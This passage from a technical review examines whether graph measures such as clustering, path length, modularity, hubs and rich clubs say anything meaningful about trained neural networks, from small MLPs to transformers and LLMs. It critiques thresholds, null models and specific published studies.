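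Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore (2012), in *On the use of correlation as a measure of network connectivity*, showed that correlation networks are inherently more clustered than random networks. Degree-preserving rewiring doesn't correct for this, because the swaps ignore the constraint that two strong correlations among three nodes place on the third. We should therefore expect almost any correlation graph to be more clustered than its rewired versions, and we can infer little about the underlying system from that difference.

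Correlation graphs of transformers can easily be misleading. Information stays in the residual stream until a later layer removes it, so activations in neighbouring layers can be similar even if neither layer does anything interesting. All the heads in a layer also receive the same vectors, which can make their outputs correlate. Partial correlation helps because it measures what two units share after accounting for the others, but estimating it for thousands of units takes a lot of data.

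### How the threshold limits the answer

Correlations are almost never exactly zero, so keeping all of them would connect every node to every other. Researchers usually discard the weak ones. In *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) kept correlations above 0.3 in two small image classifiers. They chose that value by trial, partly to keep the graph from breaking into pieces, and gave no systematic rule for choosing it. At that threshold, two units that each correlate at 0.6 with a third, and are related only through it, would correlate with each other at about 0.36 and be connected, creating a false triangle.

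A fixed cutoff gives denser graphs for models whose activations are more correlated overall. Keeping a fixed share of the pairs instead avoids this, but the share then limits what the small-world measures can show.

The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs. Keeping the strongest 25%, the density that *Looking Inside LLMs* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used for other models, leaves 2,574 edges. A graph with that many edges placed uniformly at random has a clustering of about 0.25. Clustering can't exceed 1, so the ratio of real to random clustering can't exceed about 4. Four separate cliques of 36 heads, which use 2,520 edges, would come close to that limit.

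Path length has even less room to vary. Two heads without an edge between them have 142 possible intermediaries, and in the random graph each of these has a 1 in 16 chance of sharing an edge with both. The chance that none of them does is about 1 in 10,000. Nearly all pairs are therefore one or two steps apart, and efficiency is close to

$$0.25\times1+0.75\times\tfrac12=0.625,$$

which is the highest value any graph of this density can have.

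If the 54 spare edges are used to put nine links between each pair of the four cliques, no two heads are more than three steps apart, so efficiency is at least $0.25+0.75/3=0.5$. This graph of four almost isolated groups still has at least 80% of the random graph's efficiency, so short paths at this density are hardly evidence of any particular structure.

At 1% density, the graph has 103 edges and, by the same reasoning, the clustering ratio can be at most about 100. A ratio of 3 would be close to the maximum at 25% density but fairly low at 1%. Very sparse graphs are also noisy. A random graph with 103 edges contains about half a triangle on average, so many of the comparison graphs have no clustering, and about a quarter of the heads in such a graph have no edges. At 5% density, the maximum ratio is 20 and only about 30% of the unlinked pairs in a random graph share a neighbour, so both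 measures can still vary somewhat.

### Controls

Because these measurements depend so much on density, a study should repeat them over a wide range of densities and report the highest possible score at each. Zheng and colleagues, for example, checked their results with as few as 1% of the edges. A study should do the same with different rules for selecting edges. Wang had 28,512 candidate edges between the heads of GPT-2 small, three for each pair in different layers. Keeping every edge more than two standard deviations above chance would have retained about 47% of them and made a very dense graph. He instead kept the 1,051 that stood out from other trained edges of the same kind, less than 4% of the total.

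Shuffling the weights within each matrix shows whether their arrangement matters, because it keeps the same number of large weights but moves them to random places. If a hub-like node still appears after shuffling, a few very large weights are enough to explain it. For attention heads, Wang uses a variant that randomizes the directions each head uses but keeps how strongly it uses each one. The average squared score is then one divided by the width of the residual stream, so a typical chance score in GPT-2 small is about 0.036.

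An untrained copy of the model shows what the architecture produces by itself. In Wang's untrained models, only 2–3% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance on either side. In the trained GPT-2 small, 55% of the scores for keys were that far above chance and 34% were that far below. This control is especially useful for correlation graphs, because an untrained model given the same text has the same residual connections and shared inputs, so it should have some of the same false triangles.

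Finally, a study should train several models from different random seeds. Wang ran the community-finding program on one model with ten seeds and found the same communities of heads, which shows that the program is stable, but another training run might still produce different communities. Comparing training runs also takes care. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that independently trained transformers compute the same function in residual-stream coordinates that differ by a random rotation. If so, coordinate 12 in one model has no counterpart in another until someone aligns the two, and graphs of coordinates could differ between seeds even when the models work in the same way.

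## Do clustering and path length affect how well a network performs?

Wiring has a small effect on accuracy in some image classifiers, but experiments have not shown that clustering or path length is the cause. Most of this work dates from 2019 and 2020 and concerns simple MLPs and convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. The researchers chose a graph, built a network with that wiring and trained it. Choosing the wiring before training can show that it changes performance, which can't be shown by measuring a finished model.

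### The relational graph

*Graph Structure of Neural Networks* (You, Leskovec and colleagues, 2020) tested thousands of wirings using "relational graphs". Each node in a relational graph stands for the group of units at the same position in every layer. With 512 units per layer and 64 nodes, for example, each node stands for eight units in each layer. An edge between nodes 3 and 7 lets group 3 in any layer send its output to group 7 in the next, and group 7 to group 3. Without an edge, the weights between those groups stay at zero.

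In the simplest case, a node has one unit per layer. Let $x_i^{(r)}$ be the value of node $i$ at layer $r$, and let $N(i)$ be the node itself and its neighbours. Then

$$x_i^{(r+1)}=f\Big(\sum_{j\in N(i)}w_{ij}^{(r)}x_j^{(r)}\Big),$$

where $f$ is a non-linear function. Each layer is one round of message exchange, in which every node combines what its neighbours send. The graph is the same in every round, but the weights differ. An ordinary dense layer corresponds to a complete graph, where every node links to every other and clustering and path length are both 1. In a convolutional network, the nodes are groups of channels (a channel is the output of one filter).

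The distance between two nodes in this graph is the number of rounds before one can affect the other. If a network used the eight-node graph of two cliques joined by a bridge, a signal from A1 would take three rounds to reach B1.

### 3,942 graphs at equal cost

Small-world graphs are usually generated with the Watts–Strogatz model, which places nodes in a ring, links each to its nearest neighbours, and then moves one end of each edge to a random node with some probability. Every node starts with the same degree, which limits the graphs the model can produce. Jiaxuan You and colleagues relaxed this rule in a generator called WS-flex, which gives any edges that can't be divided equally among the nodes to randomly chosen ones. They generated 2.7 million graphs of 64 nodes, divided the possible values of clustering and path length into a fine grid, and kept one graph from each occupied cell,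 which left 3,942 graphs.

A sparse network needs less computation than a dense one of the same width, so for a fair comparison, You and colleagues widened each sparse network until its number of multiplications and additions was within 0.5% of the dense network's.

For each graph, they trained a five-layer MLP on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and averaged the results of five runs. Training on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, takes far more computation, so they used only 52 of the graphs in each of four convolutional networks and 48 smaller graphs in a fifth.

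The best graph had up to 1.4 percentage points less error than the complete graph on CIFAR-10, and 0.5 to 1.2 points less on ImageNet. (The listed CIFAR-10 errors, 33.34% and 32.05%, differ by 1.3 points.) Choosing the best of thousands of graphs exaggerates the benefit somewhat. To find a more general pattern, the researchers averaged the results within each of 52 bins and drew the smallest rectangle around the bins not significantly worse than the best one. For the MLP, this rectangle spans clustering from 0.10 to 0.50 and path length from 1.82 to 2.75. The region shared by all the architectures is narrower, with clustering from 0.43 to 0.50 and path length from 1.82 to 2.28. Graphs in that region had an average error of 32.50% in the MLP.

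A gain of about one point is small compared with the effect of choosing a different kind of network. Janik and Nowak (2020) trained convolutional networks on the same dataset in *Analyzing Neural Networks Based on Random Graphs*, and the best had errors below 7%.

### Sparsity and width

Every graph except the complete one has missing edges, so sparsity alone might explain the gain. If no two nodes are more than two steps apart, the average path length is $2-d$, where $d$ is the density. Average path lengths between 1 and about 1.8 therefore mostly measure density. You et al. also found a similar U-shaped curve when they plotted error against average degree.

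Even a sparse random graph can fall inside the MLP's best region. With 64 nodes and a 20% chance of an edge between any two, such a graph has clustering of about 0.20 and a path length of about 1.86. The rectangle marking this region may also enclose some graphs that perform poorly. A random graph is less likely to fall inside the region that all the architectures share, because clustering there is at least about twice that of a random graph with the same path length. But for architectures other than the MLP, the evidence for this shared region comes from only about 50 graphs each.

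Width is another possible explanation. A hidden layer with $m$ units and density $d$ needs about $dm^2$ multiplications, so a sparser layer can be wider without needing more multiplications. Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, found that width mattered more than the number of weights in networks with fixed random sparsity, as long as the networks fitted their training data well.

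Widening the MLP also enlarges its first layer, which stays dense and takes 3,072 inputs from each image. At a width of 512, this layer already accounts for 1.57 million of the network's 2.89 million multiplications. The sparse networks therefore use more of their computation in this layer, which might help them regardless of how their later layers are wired.

### The same number of edges, arranged differently

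Comparing graphs with equal numbers of edges avoids these problems. Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) did this in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, although they wired together whole operations instead of groups of channels. Each node in their graphs is a convolution, and extra edges add almost no computation. Networks wired by the Watts–Strogatz model averaged 79.0% accuracy on ImageNet, against 77.1% for ResNet-50, a standard hand-designed network that needs similar computation but has fewer weights.

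In a smaller version of these networks, every rewired ring did better than the unrewired ring with the same number of edges, so sparsity can't explain the difference. High clustering can't explain it either, because the best setting moved each edge with probability 0.75. A triangle in the original ring survives only if all three of its edges stay in place, which has a probability of $0.25^3$, or 1 in 64. The graphs at this setting were therefore probably not much more clustered than random ones, even though they came from a small-world generator.

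Arya and Lee (2026) added modules to relational graphs in *Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance*. They divided 128 nodes into up to eight communities and varied the share of each node's edges that led to other communities, keeping the expected number of edges constant. In five-layer MLPs on CIFAR-10, error fell as that share rose, with a rank correlation of about −0.9 for eight communities. The best graphs had a modularity near or below zero. Arya and Lee conclude that a mild degree of modularity helps, but this trend suggests that most of the benefit came from the links between communities.

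Janik and Nowak found nearly the opposite for long-range links. They built 1,020 convolutional networks with about the same number of weights, and among graphs whose nodes all had the same number of outgoing edges, those with mostly short-range connections performed best. Each node already had a built-in shortcut around its own computation, which may have made long-range edges less useful. Watts–Strogatz graphs made up about 43% of the sample but 70% of the worst 50 networks, typically because they formed long chains.

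None of the 54 graph features that Janik and Nowak examined could identify the best networks by itself. A statistical model combining them picked out a group of good networks, so structure seems to matter. Boccato, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Multilayer Perceptrons*, also found that none of 27 graph measures could explain accuracy on its own. Their irregularly wired networks beat MLPs with just as many neurons and connections on difficult artificial tasks. But those MLPs had only one hidden layer, so the irregular networks may have won because they were deeper.

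In *Graph-based Neural Architecture Search with Operation Embeddings*, however, Chatzianastasis, Dasoulas and colleagues (2021) describe clustering and path length as strong indicators of performance among designs that their search program produced. These designs were very small graphs, each with only six operations between its input and output.

### Limits set by depth and task

You et al. report several cases in which their pattern fails. It reversed in a three-layer MLP, which has only one round of message exchange, so nodes two steps apart never exchange messages. The pattern held at seven layers, but an 11-layer MLP had no best region.

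Whether sparse wiring helps also depends on how hard the task is. An eight-layer convolutional network benefited from sparse wiring on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the complete graph outperformed most sparse graphs. Sparse graphs did better again when You and colleagues made the network narrower. They suggest that a network with plenty of capacity for an easy task can learn whatever structure it needs.

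Arya and Lee tested eight-layer MLPs with communities, and all of them did worse than the dense baseline. They suggest that repeated exchanges make all the nodes' values too similar, or that deep networks without residual connections are hard to train, but they didn't measure either effect. Their baseline error of 33.28% is the same as for the dense five-layer network, so a dense eight-layer network might also have done badly.

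### Hubs that researchers built in

These studies offer little evidence that hubs improve accuracy. Arya and Lee also tested scale-free graphs, in which a few nodes have far more edges than the rest. Error was lowest when the graphs had few edges, spread fairly evenly across the nodes. Boccato and colleagues placed the largest hubs near the input, near the output or in the middle, and found no significant difference. They note that networks of 128 neurons may be too small for hubs to matter.

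A trained network can still depend on its hubs. When Xie and colleagues deleted a single node from a trained Watts–Strogatz network, accuracy fell more, on average, when the node sent its output to many other nodes. But a fall in accuracy alone is weak evidence for a connective core.

Janik and Nowak made some of their networks pass everything between one processing stage and the next through a single connection, and accuracy fell. This is evidence against bottlenecks more than against cores, because a core with several parallel routes would restrict the flow of information less.

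### What a dense network learned by itself

You et al. also asked whether training would produce a similar graph without imposed wiring. They trained a dense five-layer MLP on CIFAR-10 and grouped its hidden units into 64 nodes. For each pair of nodes, they combined the weights in both directions across the hidden layers, calculated their overall size, and drew an edge if it exceeded a threshold.

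Before training, the resulting graphs looked like Erdős–Rényi graphs. Training moved them towards the best region, but they did not reach it. You et al. suggest that this gap might explain why the dense network does worse than the best sparse ones.

The result is hard to interpret because the grouping is arbitrary. In a dense MLP, unit 5 in one layer has no special relationship with unit 5 in the next. Reordering the units of one layer, which doesn't affect what the network does, could therefore produce a different relational graph. The movement may only mean that training gave some units much larger weights than others. Nodes that contain those units would tend to pass the threshold with each other, which creates triangles. Shuffling the trained weights would help test this. (Whether ordinary training produces modules is a separate question, which needs methods that don't depend on the order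 of the units.)

### Transformers

None of the experiments above tested a transformer. *A Unified and Biologically-Plausible Relational Graph Representation of Vision Transformers* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2022) measured 21 pretrained image models, most of them transformers, and trained only a new final layer on each dataset. The graph's nodes are image patches. For standard vision transformers, the edges show how strongly attention would link two patches based on their positions alone.

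On two datasets, the best models had clustering between 0.839 and 0.842 and path length between 1.256 and 1.307. These values are far from those of You and colleagues, but graphs of patches and graphs of channels are not really comparable. On a third dataset, with only 60 training images per class, the relationship was linear, with no best region in the middle. Chen and colleagues didn't vary the wiring, and the models also differed in size, design and training, so the correlation doesn't show that changing a transformer's clustering would change its accuracy.

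Researchers also use brain network science to try to make transformers more efficient. *Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks enables Transformers and LLMs* (2025) claims that transformers with sparse, brain-inspired wiring can perform as well as fully connected ones. This could be true even if clustering and path length had no effect on performance.

### The comparison with cortex

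You and colleagues describe their best graph as surprisingly similar to biological networks. They also built MLPs directly from three published maps of connections between areas of cat and macaque cortex:

| Graph | Clustering | Path length | CIFAR-10 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 1.00 | 1.00 | 33.34 ± 0.36 |
| Cat cortex | 0.55 | 1.81 | 33.01 ± 0.22 |
| Macaque visual cortex | 0.53 | 1.73 | 32.78 ± 0.21 |
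| Macaque whole cortex | 0.46 | 2.38 | 32.77 ± 0.14 |
| Region shared by all architectures | 0.43–0.50 | 1.82–2.28 | 32.50 ± 0.33 |
| Best graph | 0.45 | 2.48 | 32.05 ± 0.14 |

All three brain graphs did better than the complete graph, although the cat graph's advantage is within the margin of error. None falls inside the shared region or did as well as the average graph there. Only the macaque whole cortex graph falls inside the MLP's larger region.

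The resemblance also depends on which brain map one uses. The macaque map with 66% of all possible connections would have a path length of about 1.34, well outside the best region, if no two areas are more than two steps apart. Chen and colleagues used a different set of brain maps and found that the MLPs and convolutional networks of the 2020 study were most similar to the worm maps, whereas vision transformers resembled the rat, cat and macaque maps.

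Matching average clustering and path length are weak evidence that two networks share a design, since very different graphs can have the same values for both. A stronger test would compare each cortical graph with rewired copies that keep every node's degree. If the copies trained equally well, the particular wiring of the cortex would have made no difference. You et al. don't report such a test.

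In Janik and Nowak's experiment, graphs based on human brain scans made up about 7% of the sample but 18% of the top 50 networks. However, graphs from an artificial generator they designed were about as likely to reach the top 50. Janik and Nowak also caution that these networks are not realistic models of how the brain classifies images.

Arya and Lee tested the wiring of the *C. elegans* nervous system. The whole network of 277 neurons outperformed its frontal part, which has 131 neurons. They take this as a sign that evolved wiring is efficient. But 131 neurons picked at random from the whole network also outperformed the frontal part. The frontal neurons may be more densely connected to each other than a random sample is, in which case their worse performance could be another effect of sparsity.

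## Do the weights of trained networks form modules, hubs or rich clubs?

Training makes the weights of many image classifiers more modular than expected by chance, but the modules are usually indistinct. The evidence for hubs is weaker, because most of it comes from small networks and the studies rarely compare the trained weights with shuffled ones.

### Cutting a weight graph into modules

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for groups of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak ones to neurons outside it. In their MLP graphs, every neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. Each edge's weight is the absolute value of the network weight between two neurons, so an inhibitory connection counts as much as an equally strong excitatory one. In convolutional networks, the nodes are channels.

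They scored each division into $k$ modules $X_1,\dots,X_k$ with the normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)$ is the total weight of the edges leaving module $X_i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of its nodes' strengths. Each term is the share of a module's strength that leads outside it, so a low n-cut means clear modules. In the eight-node graph of two cliques joined by a bridge, each clique has volume 13 and one outgoing edge, so the n-cut is $2/13=0.15$.

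Filan and colleagues used 12 modules. If a graph's weight were spread evenly over all pairs of nodes, each of 12 equal-sized modules would have 11/12 of its strength in connections to other modules, and the n-cut would be 11. Their untrained MLPs had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4.

As with modularity, finding the best division exactly is impractical, so they used an approximation called spectral clustering. If $A$ is the matrix of edge weights and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of node strengths, the program computes the $k$ eigenvectors of $I-D^{-1}A$ with the smallest eigenvalues. These give every node $k$ coordinates, and the standard k-means algorithm then groups nodes whose coordinates are close together. For the eight-node graph, the first eigenvector has the same value at every node. The second is 1 at A1, A2 and A3, 0.66 at A4, −0.66 at B4, and −1 at B1, B2 and B3, so it separates the cliques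 and puts the two bridging nodes nearest the boundary. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the clusters, so this method avoids the main problem with the relational graphs of dense networks.

Depth can lower the n-cut even without training. If two adjacent layers in a long chain form a module, and the total weight between each pair of adjacent layers is similar, about half of the module's strength stays inside it. This is probably why untrained copies of VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network, had n-cuts of only 8.45 to 8.63. Such a module needn't have a specialised function.

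Filan and colleagues therefore also shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each shuffled network. They call a network relatively clusterable if its n-cut is low compared with those of its shuffled copies.

### Pruning and dropout

The MLPs in this study had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). The researchers first trained the networks normally, then pruned 90% of the weights while training continued. They also tried dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and two penalties on large weights (L1 and L2 regularisation).

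| Networks | Lower n-cut than untrained networks? | Lower n-cut than shuffled copies? |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Yes, except with L1 and pruning | Typically, if trained with dropout or pruning |
| Small convolutional networks on the same data | Yes, except with L2 and pruning | Pruning didn't help, but L2 did before pruning |
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | Only after pruning, and not with L2 alone | Only with both dropout and pruning |

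Six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet were all relatively clusterable, each with a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies. Modules therefore occur beyond toy problems, though the VGG results show that they depend considerably on how a network was trained.

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier study with the same measure, found large differences between datasets. Every pruned network trained on Fashion-MNIST had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffled copies. The same was true of two thirds of the pruned networks trained on MNIST, but only one in ten of those trained on CIFAR-10. The networks were still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

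The shuffled copies are a fairly lenient comparison, because shuffling keeps the distribution of weights in a layer but not the strength of each neuron. Pruning leaves some neurons with very few connections, and such a neuron is easy to place in the same module as its few neighbours. Swapping edges within each layer, while keeping every neuron's strength roughly constant, would be a stricter test. Filan and colleagues also discarded and retrained some L2 networks whose n-cut was close to zero because small groups of neurons had become almost detached from the rest. That was reasonable if they wanted to describe the bulk of the network, but it shows that a few stray neurons can dominate the score.

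Modularity can also fall late in training without reducing accuracy. Shine, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear reconfiguration of network edges, topology and information content*, trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on MNIST and tracked its modularity, $Q$. For roughly the first ten passes through the data, accuracy improved substantially while $Q$ barely changed. Then $Q$ rose with accuracy (correlation 0.98). Much later, $Q$ fell, though not to its initial level, while accuracy stayed high. A second network, trained on handwritten letters, changed in a similar way.

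Shine and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer specialises in particular features while $Q$ rises, and that the second layer then combines those features, which makes the network less modular. Consistent with this account, individual neurons in the first hidden layer carried less information late in training about which digit was present, while those in the second carried more. But they didn't compare $Q$ with its value in shuffled networks. The average size of the weights also grew during training, so the rise in $Q$ could partly reflect a more uneven distribution of weights.

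### Modules that do a particular job

A structural module is a group of densely connected neurons, whatever they compute. A functional module is a part of the network that performs a particular task, and its weights may be scattered across the network. Shanahan's specialist processes are functional modules, so finding structural modules is only a first step towards finding the processes that a core would connect.

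Filan and colleagues tested whether networks are more clusterable when their task favours parallel processing. They placed two shrunken digits side by side in each image. Some networks saw matching digits and had to name the digit. Others saw independent digits and had to give the last digit of their sum, which should favour processing the two halves separately. The networks trained on sums were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies, but their n-cuts were no lower than those of the networks trained on matching digits. The sum task was also harder (about 92% accuracy, against 99%), so the difference might come from difficulty and not from parallel processing.

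Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for functional modules directly. They froze a trained network and learned a mask that keeps or deletes each weight, optimising for performance on one subtask with a penalty for every weight kept. The surviving weights are therefore approximately those the subtask needs. Two functions can use different weights even when they share a neuron, which then does little more than pass signals along, so they masked weights instead of neurons.

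They first trained networks to either add or multiply two numbers, depending on an extra input. The two operations shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in the hidden layers, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. This is some evidence of specialisation. When only the addition weights remained, a simple feedforward network tended to add even when told to multiply. A recurrent network (an LSTM, which processes its input over several steps) tended to produce invalid answers, so its two operations were probably more entangled.

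Reuse was much less successful. In another experiment, a network received four numbers and had to output $a+b$ and $c+d$, using separate inputs and outputs for each pair. One adder could have served both pairs, but the networks learned a separate one for each. Deleting the weights needed for the first sum reduced the feedforward network's accuracy on that sum from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second sum was still 94%. For the LSTM, the figures were 2% and 100%. The LSTM could have used the same adder at different steps, but it learned two even when the researchers presented only one pair at a time.

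In Shanahan's account, the core gives a process access to inputs it has no direct connection to, and a shared adder would need that access. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this kind of routing is hard for standard networks to learn because the same weights have to both direct information and transform it. They also found that Transformers learned separate weights for particular combinations of commands, even though the same rules governed the other combinations. However, the adding networks were tiny, and nothing penalised them for duplicating an adder when they had weights to spare.

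### Communities in Llama and Vicuna

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) looked for modules in Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna, three related language models with about seven billion weights each. Each node in their analysis is a whole weight matrix, such as the one that produces the queries in one attention layer.

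The edges come from a chain of two associations. First, GPT-3.5 labelled up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets with the skills they require, from a list of 53 that includes working memory, planning and empathy. Second, a pruning program removed the least important weights for each dataset, which showed how much of each matrix that dataset needs. If $S_{ij}$ counts how often dataset $j$ needs skill $i$, and $M_{jk}$ is the importance of matrix $k$ to dataset $j$, then

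$$B_{ik}=\sum_j S_{ij}M_{jk},\qquad P_{kl}=\sum_i B_{ik}B_{il}.$$

$B_{ik}$ links skill $i$ to matrix $k$, and $P_{kl}$ is the weight of the edge between matrices $k$ and $l$. The edge is strong when two matrices matter for the same skills, even if neither affects the other.

This construction also gives strong edges to any matrix that tends to lose few weights in pruning. If two matrices each keep 80% of their weights on every dataset, their edge is four times as strong as the edge between two that each keep 40%, although none of the four is specialised. Lightly pruned matrices would have strong edges to all the others, including each other, so they could easily be mistaken for a rich club. Most matrices also had participation coefficients between 0.6 and 1.0, which Bhandari and colleagues interpret as strong integration between communities. But a node that connects evenly to five equal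 communities scores 0.8, so a nearly complete graph would give similar values anyway.

The communities of matrices had significantly different mixtures of skills, but the communities of skills didn't match conventional categories such as memory or language. Their agreement with those categories scored between about −0.05 and 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

Bhandari and colleagues then tested whether the communities were useful for training. Using datasets whose skills matched a community, they fine-tuned the matrices in that community, a random set of the same size, or all the matrices. Fine-tuning the matching community changed the weights most, but did not give significantly different accuracy from fine-tuning the random set. Fine-tuning all the matrices gave the best accuracy.

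This is evidence against strong specialisation, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers built each random set by replacing each matrix with one of the same kind from a layer or two away, and neighbouring layers may do similar work. The validation sets had only 100 questions. If each accuracy figure comes from one such set, its standard error could be as large as five percentage points, which could hide a modest benefit. Fine-tuning all the matrices adjusts far more weights, so its advantage doesn't show that skills depend on interactions between communities.

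### Hubs in weight graphs

Every neuron in a dense layer has the same number of connections, so any hubs must come from the sizes of the weights. In *Deep learning systems as complex networks*, Testolin, Piccolini and Suweis (2018) studied a deep belief network trained on MNIST, an older design that learns to model images without labels. It had three hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 neurons. Before training, the neurons' strengths followed a bell curve. Afterwards most were negative, with a long positive tail in which some reached 30 or 40.

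The long tail suggests that connection strength became concentrated in a minority of neurons, as the first test requires. But a large strength doesn't always indicate an important neuron. Many neurons in the last hidden layer had strengths between −10 and −8, and all responded identically to the input. Testolin and colleagues call these dead units and suggest the layer had more neurons than it needed.

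The definition of a hub also affects which neurons qualify. After discarding weak connections, Testolin and colleagues compared the average degree and strength of groups of neurons that respond to similar features. The two measures had a correlation of 0.56 in the first layer but −0.71 in the second, where groups with more connections tended to have lower strengths. Testolin and colleagues calculated strength by adding positive and negative weights, which can cancel. A neuron with weights of 5 and −5 would have a strength of zero in their study but 10 in Filan and colleagues' graphs.

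Scabini and Bruno (2021), in *Structure and Performance of Fully Connected Neural Networks*, used the same signed measure on a much larger sample. They trained 1,000 MLPs on each of four image datasets, varying only the random initial weights. On Fashion-MNIST, the average strengths of the two hidden layers alone almost completely separated the 100 most accurate networks from the 100 least accurate. Two measures of how easily a neuron reaches the others, harmonic centrality and current-flow closeness, showed no clear relation to accuracy.

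Scabini and Bruno also sorted the hidden neurons into six types, which were similar across the four datasets. In the best networks, the most common type made up about 30% of the hidden neurons and had a strength close to zero, so these networks don't seem to have relied on many neurons with extreme signed strengths. A type with high subgraph centrality, a score based on routes that start and end at a neuron, was more common in the worst networks. However, the average subgraph centrality of one hidden layer almost perfectly predicted that of the other, so the score may mainly reflect differences between whole networks rather than between individual neurons.

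These types might largely reflect the initial weights rather than training, since Scabini and Bruno didn't sort the neurons of untrained networks for comparison. They used an unusually wide range of initial weights to get varied networks, and many of the networks learned poorly. Average accuracy was 79% on MNIST but only 23% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on a set of textures, where guessing would give 10%.

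Shine and colleagues come closest to applying the third test, whether hubs connect to multiple modules. Midway through training, pixels that were more informative when active tended to spread their connections over more modules, with a correlation of up to 0.40 between this information and the participation coefficient. They call these pixels integrated hubs. However, an input pixel can only send information to modules, not receive it, so it can't be part of a core through which modules exchange information.

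Pixels at the edges of the image also had high participation. In MNIST these pixels are almost always blank, so training hardly changes their weights. Random weights spread fairly evenly over this network's ten modules would give a participation of about 0.9. A node can therefore have high participation while carrying almost no information.

### Testing for a rich club

None of these hub measures shows whether hubs connect to each other. Scabini and Bruno's eight measures don't include a rich-club coefficient. Testolin and colleagues found no clear pattern in a related property, assortativity, which is the tendency of nodes with many connections to link to each other. This doesn't rule out a rich club, because they averaged over groups of at least ten neurons, which could easily have hidden a handful of interlinked hubs.

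The layers of an MLP limit how dense a rich club can be. If the network's ten strongest neurons are all in one layer, none of them can connect to each other. If five are in one layer and five in the next, only 25 of the 45 pairs can connect, so the club's density can't exceed 0.56. The null model should therefore swap connections only within each weight matrix. Pruned networks would suit this test because their neurons have different degrees. In an unpruned network, the test would have to use weights, and the randomised copies would need to keep each neuron's strength.

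A test for a rich club in a transformer could start with the graphs of attention heads that Wang and Yamagiwa and colleagues built from weights. The randomised copies would have to keep each head in its layer, because early heads can reach more heads than late ones. A few very large weights could also distort the result, since deleting a single weight can ruin the output of some language models. Such a weight is important, but a rich club requires many strong connections among several hubs.

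## Do hubs and small-world structure appear when connections have a cost?

Recurrent networks become more modular when training penalises long connections, and some penalties also make them small-world. Interlinked hubs have appeared in a few of these networks, but they may just result from where the units are placed and how the penalty is calculated.

These networks have one hidden layer, in which every unit can send its output to every other unit at the next time step. The architecture therefore allows triangles without requiring them, and hubs can connect to each other.

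### The price of a connection

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings*. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, used it again on a larger range of networks. Each network has 100 units, spaced evenly in a box that is five units long, five wide and four high. Training minimises

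$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}+\gamma\sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}|\,d_{ij}\,c_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight between two units, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, $c_{ij}$ is their communicability and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Communicability measures how easily a signal that wanders at random gets from one unit to the other by any route. Let $M$ be the matrix with entries $|w_{ij}|/\sqrt{s_is_j}$, where $s_i$ is the strength of unit $i$. Then

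$$C=e^{M}=I+M+\frac{M^2}{2}+\frac{M^3}{6}+\dots$$

The term $M$ covers direct connections, $M^2$ covers routes of two steps, and so on, with longer routes counting for less.

Suppose unit A connects to B, and B connects to C, with a weight of 0.2 each way and no other connections. A and C have a strength of 0.2 and B has 0.4, which gives each connected pair a communicability of 0.83. If A is right next to B, their term in the penalty is $0.2\times1\times0.83=0.17$. If C is in the opposite corner of the box from B, the distance is $\sqrt{41}=6.4$ and their term is $0.2\times6.4\times0.83=1.06$. A and C have a communicability of 0.27 through B, but they add nothing to the penalty because the weight between them is zero. The comparison networks had an ordinary L1 penalty, under which each connection would add 0.2.

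The task requires a little memory and reasoning. The network's input shows a goal in one corner of a 3 × 3 grid for 20 time steps, then nothing for 10, then two possible moves for 20. The network has to pick the move that leads closer to the goal.

### Modules, small worlds and maps

Sheeran and colleagues trained 1,000 of these networks with each penalty, gradually increasing its strength, and analysed those with over 90% accuracy. They also trained 100 spiking networks per penalty to recognise spoken digits. The units in spiking networks fire in brief pulses, as biological neurons do. Modularity rose during training under both penalties, but more under the spatial one. The spatial networks also concentrated their weight in fewer connections, most of them short. In one example, the correlation between weight and length was −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 near the end, so the bias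 towards short connections seems to have weakened as training continued.

The distance between two units is the same in both directions, and the weights between pairs of units became more symmetrical as the penalty grew. A connective core needs this kind of two-way exchange, but symmetrical weights alone are not evidence of one.

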